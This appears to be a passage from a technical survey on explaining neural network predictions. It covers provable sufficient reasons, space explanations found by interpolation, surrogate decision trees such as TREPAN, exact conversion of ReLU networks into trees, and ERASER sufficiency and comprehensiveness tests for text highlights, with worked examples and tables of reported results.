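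*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm first bounds the possible damage from each feature, in parallel, closely enough to rank the features. It then uses binary search to find how many it can free, which takes a number of further queries logarithmic in the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues count the total as linear in the number of features. That is no more than the deletion algorithm needs, and the result is the smallest set instead of only a subset-minimal one.

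The drawback is that the model cannot represent interactions between features. It could not compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, for example, because the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. Refaeli and colleagues studied models that add up networks for small groups of features, so one network could take both $x_1$ and $x_2$. They proved that the problem is then as hard as it is for general networks, even when the groups have a fixed maximum size.

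They also found two ways around this. One is to require that the groups overlap only in limited ways. The other is to demand a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a shared feature takes a different value in each component. In their example, two components share $x_2$. The first contributes −2 when $x_2$ is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so $x_2$ makes no difference. But under the stronger guarantee, $x_2$ can be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, which makes the total −4, so the explanation has to include $x_2$. The stronger guarantee can add features that the rule doesn't need, but it lets the algorithm analyse each component separately. Across nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues report significantly smaller explanations than those of the standard algorithms, often in less time, and much higher accuracy than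 ordinary additive models.

### Regions of other shapes

A sufficient reason fixes some features at exact values. In the three-input network, the rule for (1, 1, 0) applies only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exactly 1, so its coverage is zero when inputs are drawn evenly from the whole space. Replacing the exact values with ranges gives the rule "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above 0.725, the label is positive", which also has no exceptions and has a coverage of 7.6%. A rule about the sum covers more, because the network's score depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ through their sum. The rule "if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.45, the label is positive" has no exceptions either, because $x_3$ can lower the score by at most 0.25. Its coverage is 15%, and it includes 55% of all positive inputs.

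Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, find rules of this freer kind. They define a space explanation as any logical formula about the inputs that guarantees a label. To find one, they start from two statements that contradict each other:

- $A$: the input is (1, 1, 0).
- $B$: the input lies in the allowed range, and the network does not label it positive.

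A solver proves that $A$ and $B$ contradict each other, and Craig interpolation extracts a statement $I$ from the proof. $I$ follows from $A$, contradicts $B$, and contains only the variables that $A$ and $B$ share, which are the input features. The original input therefore satisfies $I$, and no input that satisfies $I$ can have a different label. The condition $x_1 + x_2 > 1.45$ meets these requirements.

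This takes a single call to the solver. It took an average of 0.04 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds. An MNIST network with one layer of 200 neurons took about 10 seconds. In tests with one to four hidden layers, the running time rose steeply with depth, and more steeply than that of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+.

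The resulting rules are hard to read. They averaged 51 equalities and inequalities on the heart data and 209 on MNIST, where the interpolation algorithm designed to give the largest regions produced more than 67,000. Labbaf and colleagues could shorten the heart rules to about four conditions, which took 17 seconds per rule. The same exhaustive simplification exceeded their two-hour limit on MNIST and on a network that estimates obesity levels. A person learns little from reading 209 conditions on pixels, although a computer can check them.

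Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to deeper networks. They fix some internal ReLUs in the state they have for the explained input, either active or at zero. This leaves fewer cases to check but can make the region smaller. The explanations remain large and complex. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. Kolárik and colleagues note that methods that account for rounding exist but make the problem much harder.

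### Allowing a few exceptions

Ruling out every exception may take many extra features. Some researchers therefore ask only that

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mu}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta.$$

For a rule that allows exceptions, the precision requirement is the same as in Anchors, but the aim is to prove that the rule meets it for a stated distribution instead of estimating precision from samples. Because exceptions are allowed, we can't be certain that the rule holds for any individual input, which affects how much we can learn from it.

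The relaxation does not make the search easier. Fixing another feature never breaks an exact guarantee, but it can lower a rule's precision, so the deletion algorithm can end up keeping features it doesn't need. Suppose a classifier labels an input positive when two yes-or-no features agree, and each feature is "yes" for 10% of inputs, independently of the other. For an input where both are "yes", fixing both gives a precision of 100%, but fixing only one gives 10%, because the other is usually "no". Fixing neither gives 82%, because most inputs have "no" for both. If $\delta$ is 80%, the deletion algorithm cannot free either feature alone, so it returns both, although the empty set would also pass.

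Finding a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the exact version is easy. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this difficulty disappears if one set of features has to serve every input and only the average precision has to reach $\delta$. This average is the global sufficiency that Dasgupta and colleagues defined, for a method that always names the same features. Fixing another feature splits each region into smaller ones, which can never lower the average, so the deletion algorithm works again. It takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if $\mu$ is a fixed dataset. The guarantee then covers only that dataset, and it holds trivially if each region contains a single record.

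### Guarantees for text

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be varied by small amounts even though the word itself can't. Words with related meanings usually have similar embeddings. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) used embeddings to prove explanations for sentiment classifiers on texts of up to 100 words. They look for the smallest set of words that, when kept fixed, guarantees the label however the embeddings of the other words vary within a small neighbourhood. The search can also minimise a measure other than the number of words.

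Suppose "superb" is such an explanation for the review "The photography is superb and the ending is not bad either". The proof covers a version with "cinematography" in place of "photography" if its embedding lies within the neighbourhood. It does not cover a longer review, or one with "superb" in another position. Of the 200 reviews in the running example that contain "superb", it probably covers only this one. The neighbourhood also contains many points that correspond to no word, and a counterexample at one of them can force another word into the explanation even if no actual text would change the label.

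Bassan, Elboher and colleagues applied their abstraction method to a small network for medical text. The method took 0.66 seconds per input, and the average explanation had 6.7 features. The network's input was an embedding of the whole sentence, so these features were positions in a list of numbers. A reader has to compute a new sentence's embedding to tell whether it satisfies such a rule.

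## Can a decision tree stand in for a neural network?

An anchor or a sufficient reason explains one prediction and applies to few other inputs. A decision tree labels every input, so a tree that copied a network closely could replace many such rules. Researchers call this tree a surrogate. To build one, they run the network on many inputs and train the tree on the network's labels instead of the true ones. They then measure the tree's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network, preferably on inputs it was not trained on.

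### How TREPAN builds a tree

Each split in a tree divides the examples between two branches, so an ordinary algorithm has to choose the lowest splits from very few examples. A surrogate can avoid this problem, because the network can label any number of new inputs. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this idea in the mid-1990s in an algorithm called TREPAN. They call the network an oracle, since it supplies a label for every input that the algorithm generates. TREPAN works as follows:

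1. It labels the training examples with the network and puts them all in one leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a split could add the most fidelity. The score of a leaf is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It generates new inputs that pass every test on the path to that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples there, and labels them with the network.
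4. It finds the yes-or-no test that best separates the labels. It then tries to extend this into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. It splits the leaf and generates more inputs for each new branch. If it is 95% confident that at least 95% of a branch's inputs share a label, the branch becomes a final leaf.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

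For example, a leaf that 30% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03. TREPAN splits it before a leaf that 5% of inputs reach, with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.

The check in step 5 has the same form and the same numbers as the constraint in Anchors. It also shares the weakness of applying to generated inputs. TREPAN's inputs are even less realistic than those of Anchors, because it draws each feature separately, which breaks every link between features except those that the path enforces. Some splits may therefore separate combinations of feature values that never occur.

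Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
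| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and on protein-coding DNA they needed an average of 10 tests instead of 155. But a tree that matches most of a network's labels can still be a poor guide to its errors. On the promoter task, the network was wrong about 9.4% of the sequences and the tree about 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With two labels, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%, of the sequences. The tree therefore reproduced only 40% of the network's errors.

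### Soft trees and rules for text

Later methods, including one that Bastani and colleagues published in 2017, also chose new inputs actively. Others changed the tree itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists Frosst and Hinton's soft trees among the surrogates that learn from a network's outputs. At each split, an ordinary tree sends an input down one branch, whereas a soft tree divides it between both, in shares that depend on how far the input lies from the threshold. The output then changes smoothly, and standard neural-network training can adjust all the splits together.

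A soft decision tree gives less clear rules because it sends each input down both branches of every split, with a weight on each branch. If a tree has two levels of splits and each split sends an input right with a weight of 0.6, the rightmost leaf contributes only 36% of the output. That is the largest share of any leaf, but the label also depends on the other three. A soft tree therefore doesn't divide the inputs into separate regions the way an ordinary tree does.

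A decision tree that classifies text by testing one word at a time needs a great many tests. A 2020 survey, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, concluded that extracted trees tend to be large and are hard to apply to images, audio or language. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans tried lists of if-then rules instead. Their network sorted newsgroup messages into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography.

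They first calculated how a small increase in each word's input value would change the network's output for the topic it had predicted. They then gave each word a value of 1 if its presence in the message supported that topic, −1 if its presence counted against the topic, and 0 if the word was absent. They kept the 1,000 most informative words and ran RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, separately for each topic. One rule assigns a message to electronics if "circuit" has the value 1. It covered 32 messages, all of which the network had labelled electronics.

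The rules reproduced the network's labels with a macro F-score of 0.80. Sushil and colleagues calculated this score by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each topic, then averaging across topics with equal weight. Precision averaged 0.95, so the topic the rules assigned usually matched the network's. Recall averaged 0.69, so the rules missed, on average, almost a third of the messages the network assigned to a topic.

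The 0.80 is also a favourable figure. RIPPER's results varied widely with its settings, so Sushil and colleagues ran it many times and kept the best rules, apparently scoring them on the messages they were fitted to. A reader also can't check a rule's conditions from the text alone. To find out whether "just" has the value −1 in a new message, they would have to run the network and compute how its output responds to the word. That value also depends on the topic the network predicted, which is what the rule is supposed to reproduce.

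### What a fidelity of 97% can hide

Suppose a network flags 500 of 10,000 card payments as suspicious and labels the rest ordinary. A rule that labels every payment ordinary has 95% fidelity, but it contains no information about what makes a payment suspicious.

| Leaf | Payments | Network agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 9,370 | 98.6% |
| Suspicious, first path | 200 | 190 | 95% |
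| Suspicious, second path | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Whole tree | 10,000 | 9,740 | 97.4% |

The tree's fidelity is only 2.4 points above the constant rule's, but the tree has 240 fewer disagreements, a 48% reduction from the constant rule's 500. Fidelity, like precision, therefore needs a baseline, such as the constant rule.

Reporting fidelity separately for each label shows where the tree fails. The tree agrees with the network on 98.6% of the payments that the network calls ordinary, but on only 74% of those it calls suspicious. For the constant rule, the figures are 100% and 0%. The electronics rules of Sushil and colleagues are a real example of uneven fidelity. The counts printed beside them imply that the rules and the network agreed on whether the topic was electronics for 88.5% of the 1,579 messages. But the rules missed 147 of the 411 messages that the network had labelled electronics,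 and a rule that never chose electronics would have agreed with the network on 74% of all the messages.

A person whose payment took the second path needs to know the fidelity of that leaf, which is the precision of the path as a rule. It is 60%, which the tree's overall score doesn't show. The Gini formula for trees also averages over the leaves, so it can hide the same weakness. However, measuring a small leaf's fidelity takes extra inputs. If the network agrees with the tree on all 20 test inputs in a leaf, the leaf's true fidelity could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence.

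The tree's overall fidelity also changes with the population. Suppose the bank expands to a country where 30% of payments take the second path and 2% take the first. Even if every leaf's fidelity stays the same, the tree's overall fidelity falls to 87%. A leaf's fidelity can change too, because the new payments in it may differ from the old ones in ways the tree does not test.

### Matching a network but missing its advantage

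A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss what makes the network accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed this with linear surrogates of networks that predict numbers. Eshbaugh measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces, and also used $R^2$ to compare each model's predictions with the true values.

On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92. The network's $R^2$ on the true costs was 0.87, but the surrogate's was 0.67, worse than the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate had copied most of the network's behaviour, but not the part that made the network predict better than the linear model.

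The size of this gap is doubtful. If both linear models were the best fits on the data used for scoring, adding the difference between their predictions to the network's output would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Such a simple correction is unlikely to work so well, so the surrogate was probably not the best linear approximation of the network on those data.

If a tree and a network agree on 94% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by up to six points in either direction, and the remaining 6% may be exactly the cases where the network improves on a simpler model. The tree does not always lose that improvement. TREPAN's tree for heart disease had 94.1% fidelity and was still almost 11 points more accurate than the tree that C4.5 learned from the true labels.

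Eshbaugh also tested surrogates on shifted data. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range and only 0.29 at the bottom. At the top it was also about 0.65, but the network's typical error had risen from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate was now more accurate than the network. Fidelity did not reflect the network's loss of reliability there because it measures only how closely the surrogate matches the network.

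### Local trees and deeper networks

Fitting one tree to a whole network may be too ambitious, so some methods fit a small tree to altered copies of a single input, as LIME does with a linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares linear models, ordinary trees and soft trees as local surrogates for networks with four hidden layers, measuring fidelity by $R^2$ on the altered copies.

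Ordinary trees had higher fidelity than linear models on six of eight datasets. On California house prices, the tree scored 0.89 and the linear model 0.30. But ordinary trees scored only 0.40 on a wine dataset and 0.44 on handwritten digits. A more flexible surrogate also isn't always a closer match. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear model scored 0.87, ahead of the soft tree at 0.71 and the ordinary tree at 0.51.

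Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then varied the number of hidden layers. They report that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or dropped after two or three layers, and that the fidelity of linear models often fell below 0.2 with three or more. Their own soft trees stayed more faithful. They attribute the decline of ordinary trees to the shape of the splits. Each split tests one feature and divides the input space at a right angle to that feature's axis, so a tree needs many splits to follow a slanted or curved boundary.

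### Writing a network exactly as a tree

Slanted splits make an exact copy possible for networks that use ReLUs. A ReLU is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its input along. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$s(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

If we know which units are on, we can drop the others and remove the ReLUs from the formula. The score is then a sum of linear functions, so it is linear wherever the same units are on. Each unit switches at a flat boundary, $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$, and these boundaries divide the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. In a deeper network, the inputs to the second layer are linear within each region, so its units can divide each region again in the same way.

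*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives an algorithm that converts a network into a tree, with one split for each hidden unit and a linear function in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the same idea to networks that control machines.

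The three-input network from the discussion of sufficient reasons has two hidden units. It labels an input positive if its score, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_3 - 0.5)$, is above 0.2. The first unit is on if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and the second is on if $x_3 > 0.5$. These two tests give a tree with four leaves.

| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$? | $x_3 > 0.5$? | Score | Positive when |
|---|---|---|---|
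| No | No | $0$ | never |
| No | Yes | $0.25 - 0.5x_3$ | never |
| Yes | No | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.2$ |
| Yes | Yes | $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5x_3 - 0.75$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5x_3 > 0.95$ |

Adding the conditions in the last column as final tests gives a tree that assigns every input the same label as the network. No ordinary tree of finite size could do this, because the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 1.2$ is slanted.

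If we only want the labels, the first test is unnecessary. A positive label requires $x_1 + x_2$ to exceed 1.2 when $x_3$ is at most 0.5, and to be even larger when $x_3$ is above 0.5. Both conditions imply that $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1, so a tree that starts with $x_3$ gives the same labels with three tests. The longer tree shows which hidden units are on, so it describes part of the network's internal process, while the shorter one describes only its outputs.

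### How large the exact tree becomes

With $d$ hidden ReLUs, the tree has up to $2^d$ leaves before pruning. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units is enough to produce $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Conversely, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with slanted splits and $2^M$ leaves, so a network can compactly store a tree too large to write out.

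Many of the possible leaves are empty because their conditions contradict each other. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y = x^2$ for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but only five remained after he removed impossible and redundant tests. This smaller tree is easy to read and shows how the network behaves outside the training range. For every input above 1, the network computes $3.47x - 2.83$, so it would give 31.9 for the square of 10.

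The number of regions depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of units. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit divides the plane along a line. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k-1$ earlier lines and so adds at most $k$ regions. Twenty units therefore create at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211$ regions, far fewer than the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible combinations of states. With 20 inputs, all of these combinations can occur. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) notes that, in general, the number of linear regions a network can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

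One way to keep the tree small is to build only the branches that data reach. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, do this with the RENTT algorithm. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier algorithm that built every branch would take around $10^{57}$ seconds.

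These estimates are extrapolated from much smaller networks trained on three simple datasets. The resulting tree covers only the regions of input space that contain training records. It is exact for those records, but a new input may activate a combination of units that none of them did, and the tree then has no branch for that input until RENTT adds one.

Even a single path can be unreadable. If a network with 200 hidden ReLUs classifies images of 784 pixels, a path can have up to 200 tests, each involving all 784 pixels, for a total of up to 156,800 weights for one prediction. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, and use the trees to calculate feature importance scores instead.

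Not every network has a finite tree. Aytekin extends the result to any activation function, but a smooth function has no straight pieces, so the exact tree needs infinitely many branches. Transformers also multiply together quantities that depend on the input, so they are not linear on polytopes.

### Conditions that a path does not need

An ordinary tree with few tests is easier to read, but its paths can still be misleading because a path lists every test on the way to a leaf, including tests the prediction does not need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva studied this problem in 2022.

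Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "superb" and "cast", or both "not" and "bad", and negative otherwise. A tree can reproduce this exactly by testing the four words in that order. A review that contains "superb", "not" and "bad", but not "cast", follows the path "contains *superb*, lacks *cast*, contains *not*, contains *bad*, therefore positive". The last two conditions guarantee the label by themselves, so they form a sufficient reason, and the first two are redundant. The absence of "cast" actually rules out one of the two ways to get a positive label.

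A better tree would not solve this, because every exact tree for this classifier has to test one of the four words first. Whichever word it is, some positive review contains it without its partner and gets its label from the other pair, so the first test on that review's path is redundant. With ten pairs of words instead of two, a tree that tests them in order can produce a path of 20 conditions when two would be enough.

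Removing the redundant conditions is easy for a tree, because the deletion algorithm only has to check whether the remaining conditions allow an input to reach a leaf with a different label. The tree gives the same label to every input that satisfies the shortened rule, and the rule usually covers more inputs than the original path.

But if the tree only approximates the network, the shortened rule may be less accurate for the network than the original path. Suppose the original path leads to a leaf with 95% fidelity, and the shortened rule also covers a leaf of equal size with the same label and 60% fidelity. The rule's precision is then 77.5% for the network, though it is still 100% for the tree. Anyone who shortens a path should therefore run the network on inputs from the larger region before using the rule to explain the network.

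## What does highlighted text claim about a classifier?

A path through a decision tree lists conditions that anyone can check on a new input, but a highlight lists only words, so the reader has to supply the condition. Dasgupta and colleagues interpreted a highlight as applying to every input with the same values for the highlighted features. Which inputs fall in that region depends on what counts as a feature. Most tests of highlights use a different region, made up of altered copies of a single text.

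### Three readings of one highlight

Suppose a network labels a text positive if "not" comes directly before "bad" and the text does not contain "dreadful", and negative otherwise. It therefore labels the review "The ending is not bad" positive, and an explanation method highlights "not" and "bad". This highlight could name at least three regions of input space.

| Reading | Region | A text in the region | Label |
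|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Every text that contains "not" and "bad" | "Bad acting and not much plot" | Negative |
| Position | Every text with "not" as its fourth word and "bad" as its fifth | "The ending is not bad but dreadful" | Negative |
| Deletion | This review, with any of its other words deleted | "ending not bad" | Positive |

The deletion region contains eight texts, because each of the other three words can be kept or deleted. The network labels all eight positive, so the highlight has no exceptions under the deletion reading, though it has some under the other two readings.

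Dasgupta and colleagues tested a linear model that used only which words a review contains. Their definition gives the containment reading for such a model, and the position reading for a model in which each feature is the word at a particular position. La Malfa and colleagues' proofs for text also fix words in their positions, but they cover only small changes to the other words.

The deletion reading depends on what replaces the missing words. If any word can fill the gaps, the region includes "The dreadful is not bad", which the network labels negative.

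In the running example, the precision of "superb" was 95% among real reviews and 75% among copies with other words deleted at random. If all the other words are deleted, the network labels the review positive, so precision is 100%.

Someone who wants to predict the labels of other reviews needs the containment reading, though people may or may not read highlights this way. The deletion region contains only altered copies of a review whose label the reader already knows. But researchers can make such copies from any text, whereas there may be few real reviews that contain the highlighted words.

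### How a method chooses the words

Some classifiers predict from the highlighted text alone, but most highlights come from methods applied to a trained classifier. These methods usually score every word and highlight the words with the highest scores. The scores can come from LIME, SHAP or the network's gradients. A simpler score is occlusion, the drop in the predicted probability when one word is removed.

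The method also needs a cutoff to turn scores into a highlight. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. It sets the cutoff for each dataset at the average number of words people marked. The length of the highlight therefore depends on the annotators and not on the classifier.

Scoring words one at a time can also miss words that matter together. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive label, removing just one changes the classifier's output little. Occlusion then gives both words low scores, and the highlight may leave both out.

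The alternative is to search for a set of words that works as a whole. MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, describe in detail, does this by gradually fading words out. It gives each word $i$ a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the word's embedding $x_i$ with an uninformative one, $b_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, b_i.$$

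For text, $b_i$ is the embedding of the padding symbol, which fills up short inputs during training and which the network has learned to ignore. A word with a mask value of 1 stays as it is, and a word with a value of 0 becomes padding. Swapping $\lambda_i$ and $1-\lambda_i$ gives the complement $\tilde{x}^c$, which keeps what the mask removes. Write $p_c$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$. With the log-probability as the score, MaRC looks for the mask that minimizes

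$$-\log p_c(\tilde{x}) + \log p_c(\tilde{x}^c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma.$$

The first term is small when the kept words support the class, and the second is small when the removed words do not. The penalty $\Omega_\lambda$ is proportional to the square of the average mask value, so it favours short highlights.

The penalty $\Omega_\sigma$ favours unbroken passages over scattered words. To make this possible, MaRC does not set the mask values directly. Each word has a weight $w_i$ that also affects its neighbours, over a distance set by $\sigma_i$:

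$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big).$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $\Omega_\sigma$ is lower when the $\sigma_i$ are large, and large $\sigma_i$ give neighbouring words similar mask values. The search adjusts the weights and distances over hundreds of runs of the network. For BERT, a widely used transformer, this can take two to three minutes per text. A separate regression model then sets the percentage of words to highlight.

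Brinner and Zarrieß prefer passages because a word's meaning depends on its context. "Good" counts in favour of a film unless "not" comes before it, so a reader needs to see the neighbouring words to know that "not" is absent. Highlighting those neighbours rules out "not good" only on the position reading, because on the containment reading a text can include all the highlighted words and still have "not" before "good".

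The original version of MaRC highlights text that supports the correct label, even when the classifier predicted a different one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), a study of classifiers for European Court of Human Rights cases, uses the predicted label instead, because the correct label isn't available when a system is in use.

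### Keeping the highlight and removing it

The two usual tests of a highlight come from the ERASER benchmark. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted label for the text $x$. Let $r$ be the highlighted words alone, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r),$$

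where $p$ always refers to the label predicted for the full text. If the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, keeping only them should cost little, so low sufficiency scores are good. If the prediction needs those words, removing them should cost a lot, so high comprehensiveness scores are good.

Take the review "The photography is superb and the ending is not bad either", which the network labels positive with a probability of 0.93. The table shows possible results for three highlights.

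| Highlight | Highlight only | Rest only | ERASER sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| "superb", "not", "bad" | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| "ending" | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

"Superb" alone is nearly enough for the positive prediction, but removing it has little effect because "not bad" also supports that label. Its low comprehensiveness therefore does not mean that the network did not use it. A highlight with all three words scores well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

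ERASER computes sufficiency from a single altered text, whereas the sufficiency of a scoped rule depends on all the inputs in its region, so a highlight can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a director's name appears almost only in reviews that the network labels positive, because critics praise those films in other words. The region of reviews containing the name then has high sufficiency, but the network might give the positive label a probability of only 0.55 when the input is the name alone.

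DeYoung and colleagues average both scores over highlights containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so that the results don't depend on one cutoff. For comparison, they also rank the words at random. The table shows results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Source of word scores | Film reviews: sufficiency | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
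|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.487 | 0.081 |

LIME did best on both tests and both datasets. On e-SNLI, attention weights (numbers inside the network that control how it combines words) were worse than random on sufficiency. Every method had poor sufficiency there, at least partly because the inputs average only 16 tokens, so the shortest highlights contain at most one word.

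Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on the same film reviews. Their measure of agreement counts how well highlighted passages match those that people marked.

| Method | Agreement with people | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without $\Omega_\sigma$ | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Occlusion | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
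| Sampled Shapley values | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC's highlights agreed best with people's, and only sampled Shapley values beat MaRC on both of the other measures. Removing MaRC's preference for passages nearly halved this agreement but slightly improved comprehensiveness. MaRC may therefore highlight some words because they are next to an important word, not because the network's output depends on them.

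LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.496 in Brinner and Zarrieß's results but 0.187 in the ERASER results. Brinner and Zarrieß explained a different network, replaced words with padding, and averaged over 19 highlight lengths, up to 95% of the text. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same method and dataset.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) check whether the label changes instead of how far the probability falls. They define sufficiency as the share of tests in which the classifier gives the same label when it sees only the highlight, so higher is better. They found that highlights of single words did better on comprehensiveness, while highlights of paired phrases did better on sufficiency. This may be because phrases keep some of the context a network needs.

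### Texts unlike any in training

ERASER's LIME highlights had a sufficiency of −0.154 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A negative score means the network was more confident when given only the highlighted fragments than when given the whole passage. This is odd if confidence reflects evidence, since the whole passage contains everything in the fragments.

The main objection to these tests is that networks never see such fragments in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a network's response to them depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights. Two networks could agree on every ordinary review and still give very different probabilities when shown only the word "superb". The score would then differ between them for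 reasons unrelated to how either learned to classify reviews.

Their remedy is to train the network on each text both whole and with random words hidden, using the same label for both. Texts with hidden words are then no longer unlike the training data. The network also learns roughly how likely each label is given only the visible words, which is what a test of sufficiency is supposed to measure.

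Accuracy fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and robustness to hidden words improved by as much as 22.9 points. The highlights' scores also changed. The paper's supplement gives these scores, in percentage points, for the 500 shortest sentences in a test set of film reviews, which were short enough to try every possible highlight of the permitted lengths.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary network | Sufficiency, retrained network | Comprehensiveness, ordinary network | Comprehensiveness, retrained network |
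|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every highlight | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |

All the highlights scored worse on the retrained network. Even the best possible highlights, in the first row, scored worse, so poor searching was not the cause. The difference was much larger on SNLI, the source of the e-SNLI sentence pairs. The best highlights from a random search had a sufficiency of −1.54 on the ordinary network and 15.38 on the retrained one. A few words seemed to be enough for the ordinary network, and networks can be confident about fragments that mean nothing to people. The same kind of search could not find highlights that preserved the retrained network's confidence.

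A network's behaviour on strange text is still its own behaviour, which is one defence of the original tests. If the network labels "superb" alone as positive, the highlight is true of that text. This defence supports only the deletion reading, and does not show that "superb" had the same effect in the full review, where the network received an ordinary sentence.

Retraining produces a new network, and a highlight that is sufficient for the new network may not be sufficient for the old one. Retraining therefore helps developers who decide before training that they will need to explain the classifier, but not someone who has to explain a decision an existing classifier has already made.

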